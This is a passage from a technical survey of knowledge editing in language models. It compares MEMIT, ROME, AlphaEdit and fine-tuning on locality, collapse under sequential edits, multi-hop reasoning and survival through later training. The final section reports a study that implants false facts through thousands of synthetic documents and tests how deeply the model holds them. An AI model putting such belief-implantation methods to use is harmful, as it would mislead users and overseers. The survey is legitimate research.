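| zsRE | Llama 3 8B | 26.2 | 64.5 | 99.0 | 23.3 | 40.6 | 75.8 |
| zsRE | Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 3.3 | 98.9 | 19.6 | 3.0 | 49.6 |
| zsRE | Qwen2.5 7B | 39.6 | 2.7 | 98.9 | 32.1 | 2.3 | 74.4 |
| CounterFact | Llama 3 8B | 71.9 | 94.3 | 99.7 | 48.5 | 39.9 | 33.2 |
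| CounterFact | Mistral 7B | 37.8 | 6.7 | 99.7 | 28.2 | 6.7 | 39.5 |
| CounterFact | Qwen2.5 7B | 68.4 | 32.2 | 99.7 | 40.9 | 18.1 | 11.8 |

LocFT-BF had the highest efficacy in all six tests, led by a wide margin on zsRE's paraphrases, and lost at most 3.4 points of general ability. MEMIT reduced Llama 3 8B's general ability from 57.3 to 25.7 per cent on zsRE and to 19.3 on CounterFact. AlphaEdit preserved general ability fairly well in that model but not in the other two.

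LocFT-BF scores lower than MEMIT on CounterFact's paraphrases for Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Yang and colleagues point out that these prompts put unrelated text before the question, and that MEMIT and AlphaEdit optimise their edits with random text in front of the prompt. When they gave LocFT-BF five versions of each edit prompt with unrelated text in front, its paraphrase scores rose to 50.9, 49.7 and 44.9 per cent on the three models, all higher than MEMIT's. The lead is small on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and the added examples closely resemble the test prompts.

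Changing the software made an even bigger difference. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with LlamaFactory, a general fine-tuning library, without the added examples. LocFT-BF's paraphrase score on CounterFact rose from 33.2 to 71.5 per cent on Llama 3 8B and from 11.8 to 41.8 per cent on Qwen2.5 7B. They think the increase comes from implementation details, such as whether the code averages the loss over tokens or over examples. If such details can more than double a score, small differences between published fine-tuning results mean very little.

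The researchers also used LlamaFactory to train all of a model's weights. For Llama 3 8B on CounterFact, this raised the paraphrase score further, to 95.1 per cent, but lowered the general-ability score to 31.5. They call full fine-tuning too destructive to use, although Qwen2.5 7B lost no general ability on zsRE.

### Going back to old edits

LocFT-BF trains on all 3,000 edits in every pass, which gives it an advantage over strict sequential editors. MEMIT and AlphaEdit write edits in successive batches without returning to earlier ones, and their accumulated updates can degrade the model. The comparison therefore reflects differences in both the editing method and access to earlier edits.

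Yang and colleagues reply that real updates rarely arrive strictly one by one. When a new edit arrives, the editor can add it to the stored set and train again, or wait until several have collected. This is practical for a few thousand edits. At the reported 0.27 seconds per edit, a full run over 3,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3 8B takes about 14 minutes. But the editor has to keep every past edit, and each new run takes longer as the set grows.

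MEMIT can also write a large set of edits at once, so the comparison by Gangadhar and Stratos, which gave both methods all 10,000 edits together, is fairer. Fine-tuning scored 86.5 and MEMIT scored 85.8. Fine-tuning was already breadth-first in that experiment, but it scored only 54.3 without the paraphrases and random facts, so breadth-first order is not enough to protect neighbouring facts.

### General ability is not locality

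Yang and colleagues did not measure locality in their main results or appendices. They measured general ability instead, which they consider a more direct and rigorous test of damage. However, an edited model can keep its scores in mathematics and translation and still give Glasgow as the location of every organisation in Ankara.

Jeong and colleagues ran the missing test. The "ordinary loss" in their comparison was LocFT-BF, run with its official code and published settings. The table shows what percentage of next-token predictions on locality prompts stayed the same after 3,000 edits.

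| Dataset | Model | AlphaEdit | LocFT-BF |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | Llama 3 8B | 15.8 | 1.9 |
| CounterFact | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.1 | 8.1 |
| zsRE | Llama 3 8B | 36.1 | 51.2 |
| zsRE | Qwen2.5 7B | 20.4 | 68.7 |

On CounterFact, LocFT-BF changed almost every prediction about neighbouring subjects. Two repeat runs on Llama 3 8B with different random seeds gave nearly the same result. The measure used for these changes is much stricter than the 2022 neighbourhood score, so a score of 1.9 per cent does not mean that the model got 98 per cent of the facts wrong, and the table cannot be compared with the older figures. AlphaEdit also does badly, and LocFT-BF beats it in three of the four rows.

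Jeong and colleagues also checked what the changed predictions became under the version of their loss that has only the ceiling. On CounterFact with Llama 3 8B, 98 per cent of the predictions changed, but only 19 per cent switched to the new answer from the same record. The model had learned 3,000 new answers, so some of the other changed predictions may have come from other edits, which this analysis would not detect.

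The two groups' results differ even on general ability. Yang and colleagues report that Llama 3 8B's score fell from 57.3 to 57.1 per cent after 3,000 CounterFact edits, whereas Jeong and colleagues found that it fell from 62.1 to 41.9. On zsRE, both found almost no loss. The different starting scores show that they ran the benchmarks somewhat differently, but neither study explains the much larger gap between their scores after the CounterFact edits.

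The largest runs all used zsRE, the dataset on which LocFT-BF does best. Yang and colleagues made 100,000 edits to Qwen2.5 72B, a model about ten times the size of those in most editing studies. Efficacy was 99.8 per cent, paraphrase accuracy was 57.6 per cent, and general ability fell only from 64.8 to 62.5. They did not run MEMIT or AlphaEdit at that scale. Jeong and colleagues made up to 150,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. LocFT-BF's locality fell from 51 per cent at 3,000 edits to about 30 per cent, while their own loss function kept locality at around 60 per cent with similar efficacy.

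## What happens when closed-form edits accumulate

In the comparison at 3,000 edits, MEMIT and AlphaEdit wrote their edits in successive batches without revising earlier ones. The derivations of ROME and MEMIT don't cover this case, because both describe a single write to an unedited matrix. MEMIT can also write all its edits in one batch, which worked much better in an early large test than writing them one by one with ROME.

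### Ten thousand edits

Meng and colleagues made 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J with each of four editors. MEMIT wrote all the edits at once, fine-tuning with weight decay trained on the whole set, and ROME made the edits one at a time. In the table, consistency measures how well the text the model generates fits the new facts.

| Editor | Edit prompts | Paraphrases | Neighbourhood prompts | Score | Fluency | Consistency |
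|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 22.4 | 622 | 29.4 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 | 620 | 40.1 |
| fine-tuning with weight decay | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 67.6 | 294 | 15.9 |
| ROME, one edit at a time | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 | 590 | 3.3 |
| MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 23.1 | 618 | 31.1 |

Fine-tuning had the highest efficacy, but it made the model's text extremely repetitive. MEND left the model almost unchanged. ROME scored about 50 per cent on all three tests, which is what a model would score by choosing between the old and new answers at random. The ROME-edited model's text was still varied but had very little to do with the subject. On zsRE, that model answered only 0.9 per cent of unrelated questions correctly, down from 27.0 per cent before editing.

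ROME worked well for up to 10 edits and began to get worse at 32. This does not show that its formula is worse than MEMIT's, because MEMIT wrote the edits together while ROME wrote them one at a time. ROME's code also used mismatched keys, an error nobody had found yet.

### Sudden collapse under ROME

In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J over sequences of 1,000 edits. About every ten edits, they checked how many earlier edits were still in place and how well the model did on four language-understanding tasks.

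Under ROME, nearly every new edit worked at first, while the neighbourhood score and the number of surviving edits slowly declined. Then, somewhere between about 100 and 1,000 edits, the model abruptly lost most of the earlier edits and failed at the tasks, and new edits started to fail too. Capped fine-tuning caused no sudden collapse but erased earlier edits much faster. Only a handful survived at any time, as one would expect from depth-first training.

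A single edit caused each of ROME's collapses. When Gupta and colleagues made the same edit to a fresh model, it also broke, and the edited layer moved about 400 times as far from its original weights as after a normal edit. They called such edits "disabling edits" and concluded that these were a fundamental limitation of ROME.

Two months later, two of the same researchers corrected that conclusion in *Rebuilding ROME*, which traced the collapses to the mismatched keys. With $\bar k$ for the averaged key and $k_o$ for the key from the bare edit prompt, the code computed

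$$\Delta W = \frac{(v_* - Wk_o)\,(C^{-1}\bar k)^{\top}}{\bar k^{\top}C^{-1}k_o}$$

where the derivation has $\bar k$ throughout.

*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* measured both parts of this fraction in GPT-2 XL. For the facts that broke the model, the denominator averaged 0.04 in size, compared with 9.6 for other facts, while the numerator was only about twice as large as for other facts. The worst of these edits raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, from 69 to about 26,000. When the edits used one key throughout, perplexity stayed below 71.

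Nearly all the facts whose edits made GPT-2 XL and GPT-J collapse had a one-token subject at the start of the prompt. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, and in these models its key is very different from the key of the same word later in a text. Llama and Mistral models mostly avoid the problem because their tokenizers put a special token at the start of the input. Without that token, the edits made these models collapse too.

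Correcting ROME's code greatly improves its results over long runs of edits. *Rebuilding ROME* reports that after 5,000 sequential edits to GPT-J, the original code had an overall score of 57.5 and the corrected version 80.2. Efficacy rose from 62.4 to 97.9 per cent and paraphrase generalisation from 59.1 to 96.2. Meng and colleagues ran their comparison before anyone had found the error, so the error probably explains much of why ROME scored only 50.3.

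The error does not explain every collapse. Gupta and colleagues also used MEMIT to edit GPT-J one fact at a time, and sudden forgetting began after about 1,400 edits. The edit that triggered it did not cause sudden forgetting when they applied it to a fresh model, so MEMIT's collapse must depend on the earlier edits.

### The slow decline that remains

The corrected ROME code still damages neighbouring facts as edits accumulate. The neighbourhood score was 80.6 per cent when each of the 5,000 edits went into a fresh copy of GPT-J, but 59.5 per cent when they all went into the same copy.

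One cause is that keys overlap, so each new edit slightly changes the output for the keys of earlier edits, and thousands of these changes add up. The editor computes $C$ once, from the unedited model, so the formula does not specifically protect the new values of facts edited since then. MEMIT avoids this within a batch, because the term $K_1K_1^{\top}$ contains the keys of all the new facts, but ordinary MEMIT drops that term before the next batch. When edits span several layers, $C$ also becomes out of date because changes to the lower layers alter the keys that reach the upper ones.

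These are faults in the formula's inputs, and an editor can fix the first by adding the keys of past edits to $C$. Even with correct inputs, the formula is limited because a matrix has only so many independent directions. The more facts it has to fit, the more their keys overlap and the less accurately it can fit them all.

The weights also grow. In a 2025 study of early stopping, Gupta and colleagues measured this growth in Llama 3 8B over 10,000 edits in batches of 100. The norm of the edited matrices (the square root of the sum of their squared weights) increased with every update, roughly doubling with AlphaEdit and growing more than tenfold with MEMIT.

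Larger weights produce larger outputs, and each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the edited layers increasingly dominate it. Before editing, the MLP in layer 8 contributed about 1 per cent of the total length of all the vectors the layers add. Its share rose to 7 per cent after AlphaEdit and almost 40 per cent after MEMIT. The five layers edited by MEMIT together accounted for 85 per cent. Gupta and colleagues argue that this dominance helps edits succeed at first, but later hides information that other tasks need.

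To test this, they added a penalty $\lambda_n\lVert \hat W - W_0\rVert^2$ to MEMIT's objective. This keeps the closed form and adds only one term to it:

$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top} + \lambda_n I)^{-1}$$

After 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, ordinary MEMIT scored close to 50 per cent on all three CounterFact tests. With the penalty, it scored 85.7 per cent on edit prompts, 77.1 on paraphrases and 58.5 on neighbourhood prompts. Adding early stopping raised each score by one to three points, and the model's average performance on six other tasks stayed close to its original level. The improvement from the penalty doesn't prove that dominance in the residual stream caused the damage, because the same term also prevents large weight changes along directions that the sampled keys rarely use, where $C_0$ offers little protection.

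### Edits that write too little or spill over

Even in a single batch, an edit can fail to change the answer, or it can change neighbouring facts too. *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (Baghel, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) calls these failures "UnderEdit" and "OverEdit".

MEMIT's formula makes some UnderEdit likely because it writes only part of each residual. Baghel and colleagues therefore repeat the whole edit. After each round, they measure the perplexity of the new answers twice, once with the edited weights and once with the ideal hidden state inserted directly, and stop when the two values differ by no more than 1. Most of the gain comes from repeating the write rather than from recomputing the ideal state, which changes little between rounds.

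In the algebra for a single fact and layer, if each round writes half of what is missing, four rounds write 94 per cent of the full change. With a fixed target value, further rounds converge to the update that ROME would make. Repetition therefore gradually undoes the compromise between old and new facts that $\lambda$ was meant to set.

With 1,000 edits to GPT-2 XL, four rounds of MEMIT raised the share of edit prompts with the new answer as the top prediction from 79.0 to 99.7 per cent, and the share of paraphrases from 22.0 to 35.7 per cent. The share of neighbourhood prompts that kept the old answer fell from 75.0 to 68.7 per cent. GPT-J had little room to improve, as one round already reached 99.0 per cent on the edit prompts. In Llama 2 7B, a second round of MEMIT broke the model, cutting efficacy from 91.7 to 14.3 per cent and raising perplexity on ordinary text from 42 to over 9,000.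 A second round of PMET, a relative of MEMIT that searches for separate attention and MLP targets, caused no such damage in the same model.

To reduce OverEdit, Baghel and colleagues change the search for the value. Suppose the edit makes Honda the producer of the iPad. The search also runs the trial vector on a prompt about the iPhone 11 and adds

$$-\log P_{\delta}(\text{Apple} \mid \text{iPhone 11 is produced by})$$

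to the loss. This does nothing about the overlap between the two keys, but it favours a value that does less harm if some of it reaches the neighbour. It reduced OverEdit by up to 6 percentage points, a much smaller gain than repetition's reduction in UnderEdit of up to 38 points.

### Writing only where stored keys are absent

*AlphaEdit* (Fang et al., 2024) protects old facts more strictly, by seeking a weight change that maps every old key to zero. Such a change leaves the layer's output for those keys the same, however large the edit is.

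To find such changes, AlphaEdit splits the matrix of old-key statistics into its eigenvectors, $K_0K_0^{\top} = U\Sigma U^{\top}$. Each eigenvalue measures how strongly the old keys use one direction. The editor collects the eigenvectors with eigenvalues close to zero in a matrix $U_0$, and forms the projection

$$P = U_0U_0^{\top}$$

For any matrix $\tilde\Delta$, the change $\tilde\Delta P$ acts only on the part of a key that lies in these nearly unused directions. With $K_p$ for the keys of earlier edits, AlphaEdit minimises

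$$\lVert (W+\tilde\Delta P)K_1 - M_1\rVert^2 + \lVert \tilde\Delta P K_p\rVert^2 + \mu\lVert\tilde\Delta P\rVert^2$$

The three terms fit the new facts, protect earlier edits and keep the change small. Let $\Delta = \tilde\Delta P$ and $R = M_1 - WK_1$. Since $P^2 = P$, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\Delta\,(K_pK_p^{\top}P + K_1K_1^{\top}P + \mu I) = RK_1^{\top}P$$

and therefore

$$\Delta = RK_1^{\top}P\,(K_pK_p^{\top}P + K_1K_1^{\top}P + \mu I)^{-1}$$

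The protection is exact only for directions that the old keys never use. With 100,000 sampled keys, there are probably no such directions, so the editor has to choose a cut-off below which a direction counts as unused.

The small example with two weights shows the problems this choice can cause. Its old keys use the first direction nine times as heavily as the second. If the cut-off treats the second as unused, only the second weight can change, and without the size penalty the change that turns Gazi University's output from 1 to −1 is $(0, -2)$. AnadoluJet's output then moves from 1 to 3, which still means "Ankara", but the output is not preserved. The paraphrase, with key $(3, 0)$, has no component in the second direction, so its answer doesn't change.

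### Reproducing AlphaEdit

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) repeated the original tests with 2,000 edits in batches of 100. On Llama 3 8B, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, its efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores on CounterFact were all within about one point of the published ones. But the neighbourhood scores were 8 to 21 points lower than before editing, so protecting sampled keys did not fully protect neighbouring facts.

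AlphaEdit also worked well on Qwen2.5 3B but failed on Gemma 2 2B and Phi-3. Efficacy on Gemma 2 2B reached only 45.3 per cent. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that an extra normalisation step after the MLP breaks the method's assumptions by rescaling the edited matrix's output. The failure on Phi-3 is harder to interpret. The unedited model already preferred the false answer on 46 per cent of edit prompts, compared with 8 to 22 per cent for the three original models, so the test itself may be flawed.

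They then continued to 10,000 edits. The table gives efficacy in per cent.

| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1 | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 15.7 | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2 | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |

Suresh and Hariharan conclude that AlphaEdit's protection breaks down at around 5,000 edits, but I doubt the figures for that point. In GPT-J, about 2,600 edits had failed after the first 5,000, but only about 220 had failed after all 10,000. AlphaEdit never revisits old edits, so it is hard to see how it could have repaired more than 2,000 of them. Suresh and Hariharan acknowledge that GPT-J's recovery may be an artefact of the evaluation.

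The result for Llama 3 8B at 10,000 edits is more reliable because the 2025 study by Gupta and colleagues found a similar efficacy, 72.7 per cent. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1. Its score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones, dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits.

The edited models' text was often incoherent, even after only 2,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan found a fault in the code that generates text from several prompts together. Replacing that code improved the text from the unedited models but not from the edited ones, so they could not tell whether the code or the edits caused the remaining problem.

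### Getting the batch result one edit at a time

Much of the damage from sequential editing is avoidable in principle. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, show that an editor can receive facts one at a time and still end up with exactly the matrix that MEMIT would have produced in one batch. It keeps two running sums,

$$A_t = C_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{t} k_ik_i^{\top}, \qquad B_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} r_ik_i^{\top}$$

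and sets $W_t = W_0 + B_tA_t^{-1}$. Each residual $r_i = v_i - W_0k_i$ comes from the original model. If $\Delta_t = W_t - W_0$ is the total change so far, the same result follows from the update

$$\Delta_t = \Delta_{t-1} + (r_t - \Delta_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top}A_t^{-1}$$

The expression in brackets equals $v_t - W_{t-1}k_t$, the residual on the current, edited matrix. An ordinary sequential editor that adds past keys to its statistics would therefore make the same update if it used the same value $v_t$. In practice its value differs, because it searches for $v_t$ on the edited model. For a single layer, this part of the gap between sequential and batch editing comes entirely from that difference in values.

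Liu and colleagues also derive limits on how fast the weights can grow. For example, suppose a layer has a single weight, every key is 1, $C_0$ is 1, and every edit has the same residual $r$. An editor that ignores earlier edits adds $r/2$ each time, so after 100 edits the weight has moved by $50r$. An editor that adds past keys to its statistics takes steps of $r/2$, $r/3$, $r/4$ and so on, which total about $4.2r$. The batch solution moves the weight by only $0.99r$. In general, the limit grows in proportion to the number of edits for the first editor, with the logarithm of that number for the second, and not at all for the batch solution.

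These are worst cases, since growth like this requires targets that keep moving. If all 100 edits had the same fixed target, the residual would shrink as the output approached it, and none of the three methods would overshoot. A search on an edited model can produce moving targets because it adds a further change to the layer's current output. The logarithmic and constant limits also assume that the edited keys together cover every direction, which in Llama 3 8B takes at least 14,336 edits, more than the 10,000 that Liu and colleagues made.

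Their experiments still rank the methods in the same order. With one edit per update, methods that did not account for earlier edits usually failed within a few hundred edits, while those that kept past keys lasted for thousands. Trimming each update after computing it, for example by setting its smallest entries to zero, delayed collapse by only a few hundred edits.

With the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT, Qwen3 8B still gave the new answer to 91.3 per cent of CounterFact edit prompts after 10,000 edits, down from 98.8 per cent after 1,000. Its MMLU score fell only from 72.5 to 70.5 per cent over the same period. After 10,000 edits, accuracy on paraphrased prompts was much lower than on the edit prompts, at 49.0 per cent. This version of MEMIT prevented collapse but did not keep the edits local. Only 11.3 per cent of locality prompts kept the original answer as the top prediction after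 1,000 edits, and 8.8 per cent did after 10,000.

Rounding errors can undo part of the gain. The fastest version of the method updates the inverse of $A_t$ at each step instead of recomputing it, and makes 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in about 9 hours, compared with 16 for ordinary MEMIT. But rounding errors accumulate over the steps, and in Qwen3 8B this version reached only 81.2 per cent efficacy after 10,000 edits. Recomputing the inverse each time raised efficacy to 88.2 per cent, and computing the whole change afresh from $A_t$ and $B_t$ raised it to 91.3 per cent, the same as true batch editing.

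The equivalence also requires the keys and residuals to stay fixed, as they do when one layer is edited or several layers are edited independently. MEMIT as Meng and colleagues published it does not meet this condition, because each layer's edit depends on the edits below it. Sequential and batch edits can then give different results, and Liu and colleagues report that the sequential result is sometimes better.

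## Reasoning from an edited fact, and keeping it through later training

CounterFact and zsRE mostly test whether an edited model repeats the new fact and leaves other facts unchanged. A successful edit doesn't guarantee that the model will also draw inferences from the new fact or retain it through later training. For example, a model edited to place Gazi University's headquarters in Glasgow should also place them in Scotland, and should still do so after further training on something else.

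### Why an edit works in one direction

Meng and colleagues point out that MEMIT has to write "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" as separate facts. To write the first, the editor attaches a new value to the key for "Tim Cook". The prompt "The CEO of Apple is" has "Apple" as its subject instead. The formula changes the layer's output for other subjects' keys as little as it can, which keeps the edit local but also prevents it from working in reverse.

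Fine-tuning one layer on one sentence has a similar limit, because plain gradient descent attaches new outputs only to the keys of the edit prompt's tokens. The key of a one-token target answer isn't among them, because the answer comes after the prompt. A question about which university has its headquarters in Glasgow may share words such as "headquarters" with the edit prompt, but neither method has trained the model to answer "Gazi University".

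### Testing the consequences of an edit

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests what follows from an edit. Of its 4,000 edits, 2,000 add recent true facts and 2,000 write false ones, half of them about popular subjects. Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 questions, generated from Wikidata with hand-written rules and templates.

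One edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The table shows four of the six tests, with examples from this edit and the average accuracy (in per cent) of three editors on GPT-2 XL.

| Test | Example | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Carminowe's sibling is Prince | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Compositionality I | the professions of Prince's siblings | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
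| Compositionality II | the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother stays the same | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

The other two tests check whether the edit also works for "Prince Roger Nelson" and whether the model still names Prince's real sister, Tyka Nelson, as a sibling.

These scores are low even though Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked, and only questions for which the model could already produce the necessary facts. The relation specificity scores show that, after an edit, the model got wrong more than 60 per cent of the other facts about the edited subject that it had previously got right. This is consistent with the overfitting to the subject reported in EVOKE.

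Logical generalisation, which includes reversed relations such as the one between siblings, was the weakest of the four for ROME and MEMIT. Accuracy also depended heavily on the subject. With ROME on GPT-J, it was 53.8 per cent for randomly chosen subjects but 5.5 per cent for popular ones, which have many more related facts to update.

Compositionality II questions never name the edited subject. The model first has to work out, for example, that the founder of Paisley Park Records is Prince, and by then the computation may already have passed the edited layer. *SUIT* (2025) reports that on 100 edits of popular subjects, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and its own method all scored zero on this test. The 38 and 39 per cent scores in the table suggest that an edit can sometimes work without the name, but the large gap between those scores and the zeros is hard to explain.

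Accuracy on other names for the subject was at least 86.8 per cent in every setting. This is surprisingly high, since ROME succeeded on only 61 per cent of reworded subjects in tests by Yan and colleagues. RippleEdits includes an alternative name only if the model could already answer the question using that name, which probably makes the test easier.

Cohen and colleagues did not test plain fine-tuning. The closest method they tested was MEND, which transforms the fine-tuning gradient. They also tested a baseline that leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that". On the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this baseline beat ROME by an average of 29 points. The model can therefore reason from a new fact given in the prompt, even when editing its weights does not lead it to the same conclusions.

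### Letting the model reason in steps

An edited model can also write out the edited fact before reasoning from it. In October 2026, Ye and colleagues asked edited models EVOKE's multi-hop questions as ordinary chat messages and let them answer freely. On the question about the famous food of Spike Hughes's city, for example, the edited model can first write "Philadelphia" and then recall cheesesteaks. The edit only has to supply the city, which is what it was made to do.

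They made one edit at a time and had another language model score each answer for how well it followed from the new fact. The table gives the average scores out of 100.

| Model | No edit | FT | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4 | 17.8 | 9.6 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.0 | 16.6 | 21.6 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 6.4 | 49.6 | 43.0 | 65.8 | 60.8 |

ROME and MEMIT do much better here than earlier multi-hop tests suggest. When Ye and colleagues scored the same kind of question by the probabilities of fixed answers, the target answer was more probable than the right one on 29 to 45 per cent of questions after these edits. Much of the apparent failure to reason therefore came from requiring the model to give the final answer immediately.

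For ROME on Qwen3.5 9B, the judge gave most answers either full marks (56.7 per cent) or zero (24.2 per cent). The edited model worked through the steps in order in 81.3 per cent of its correct answers, close to the 75 per cent for the unedited model's correct answers.

Ye and colleagues argue that stronger models reason better from edits, citing MEMIT's score, which rose from 47 on a half-billion-parameter model to 60.8 on Qwen3.5 9B. But the small model's score is already more than three quarters of the larger one's, and the four models tested come from three different families.

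The results for fine-tuning are less informative about its potential. After FT, all three models in the table preferred the target answer to the right one on 92 to 98 per cent of questions about other subjects. A model that outputs "Philadelphia" wherever anyone comes from will rarely get to a conclusion that follows from the edited fact, such as cheesesteaks. Fine-tuning with better data or settings might do much better, but Ye and colleagues did not include such a version.

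Reasoning in steps could also help with questions that don't name the subject. If the model first writes that Prince founded Paisley Park Records, the text then contains his name, and the name's key can retrieve the edited value. Reasoning in steps helps less with reversed questions, because the model would have to think of the right subject before it could check the fact. EVOKE's multi-hop questions name the subject, so this experiment tests neither case.

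### Training an edited model on something else

Developers often fine-tune a model for a new task after editing it. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared how this affects edited facts and facts from pre-training. They took 50 facts that GPT-2 XL knew and changed them with FT, ROME, MEMIT or MALMEN, a trained editor related to MEND. They then fine-tuned each edited model on one of four kinds of data: web text, true CounterFact statements, film reviews to classify, or instructions with answers. They removed texts that shared important words with the tested facts, to avoid teaching the model anything about those facts.

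After fine-tuning, the model kept about 80 per cent of a separate set of 100 pre-trained facts, whichever editor was used, but it generally lost more of the edited facts. ROME and MEMIT edits survived least often on three of the four kinds of data, though ROME edits survived best on the CounterFact statements. Wen and Zhang suspect that training on the same sentence format as the edits helps preserve them.

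In one of their examples, ROME edited the model to name Apple as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5. Right after the edit, "Apple" had a probability of 99.2 per cent. It fell to 29.7 per cent after less than half a pass through the web text and to 4.9 per cent after 1.2 passes. Pre-trained facts started with much lower probabilities but lasted longer, so making the target answer nearly certain does not make an edit durable.

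The old answer, "Microsoft", did not come back either; "Intel" became the most likely answer. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't simply undo an edit, and a model that has lost an edit may give an answer that was never right.

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison, covering 254 combinations of model, editor, number of edits and fine-tuning method. The table shows the efficacy of 1,000 zsRE edits before and after they fine-tuned the models on commonsense questions.

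| Model | Editor | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 81.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 24.4 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that AlphaEdit's edits decay more than MEMIT's. The difference is clearest in GPT-2 XL, where full fine-tuning removed most of AlphaEdit's edits but caused no net loss of MEMIT's. In Llama 2, AlphaEdit also loses more points than MEMIT, but it starts much higher and still finishes ahead. Someone choosing an editor for Llama 2 would care more about how many edits remain after fine-tuning than how many were lost.

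The ranking is less certain on CounterFact. For 10,000 edits to GPT-J, Cheng and colleagues report that LoRA fine-tuning undid 22.4 per cent of MEMIT's successful edits and 3.5 per cent of AlphaEdit's. But they also report that MEMIT's efficacy fell by 4.8 points, from 99.1 per cent. The two results for MEMIT cannot both be right if they use the same definition of success, because too few edits had failed before fine-tuning for later successes to offset the losses.

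They suggest that AlphaEdit is fragile because it writes in directions that existing knowledge barely uses, so fine-tuning can overwrite them without raising its loss. The algebra of plain gradient descent suggests otherwise, since the weight change is built from the new data's keys and hardly affects directions those keys don't use. Adam can still change those directions. Another possible cause is that fine-tuning earlier layers shifts the subject's key. AlphaEdit relies on a small part of that key, so even a small shift could weaken the edit.

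### Protecting the edited layer

Wen and Zhang found that leaving the edited layer out of fine-tuning helps an edit survive. When they fine-tuned only the layers above layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, edited facts lasted as well as pre-trained ones. When they fine-tuned five layers at a time, edits survived least often if those five were centred on the edited layer. But freezing layers makes the new task harder to learn.

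Cheng and colleagues report the opposite for AlphaEdit in Llama 2. With 1,000 CounterFact edits, efficacy was 90.6 per cent after they trained all the layers but only 60.3 per cent after they trained just the unedited ones. However, their figures for training all the layers, with both 100 and 1,000 edits, are identical to figures they give elsewhere for GPT-2 XL. In their main results for Llama 2, efficacy was 52 to 57 per cent after LoRA or DoRA, a variant of LoRA. If they reported the GPT-2 XL figures for Llama 2 by mistake, training only the unedited layers preserved slightly more edits than training all the layers, and the two studies agree.

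### Training on thousands of documents about one fact

Each edit so far starts from one sentence or a few versions of it. Synthetic-document fine-tuning instead trains the model on thousands of invented articles, textbook passages and other texts in which the new fact is true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this method with AlphaEdit and prompting, using 24 false facts and Llama 3.3 70B. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F.

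For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world where it is true. A language model turned this description into 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, for roughly $80. They then used LoRA to train the original model on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

AlphaEdit needs short statements about a subject and an object, so the description had to be split into single claims. This was awkward because a claim such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" doesn't identify the amendment, but adding context changes the key at the subject's last token, so the key represents more than the subject.

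Slocum and colleagues measured how deeply the model held each fact in three ways:

- **Use in other tasks.** The model had to write code for a smart oven, for example, or estimate a bakery's maintenance costs.
- **Resistance to challenge.** They told the model that it had just been trained on something false, asked it to find errors in a text that stated the fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns.
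- **Internal representation.** They trained simple classifiers to separate true from false statements by the model's activations, then checked how these classified the new fact.

AlphaEdit did poorly on all three. It often implanted one part of the story but not the whole story coherently, and adding rewordings of each claim did not reliably help. Prompting worked well in other tasks but failed when the belief was challenged. Document training usually did well on all three. Letting a model reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, barely weakened the new belief.

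It was less successful with facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to treat gravity as following an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. A stricter classifier, trained to detect implanted falsehoods, also caught most of the false facts, missing only the most plausible ones, which concerned recent events.

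### Varied text and the same loss

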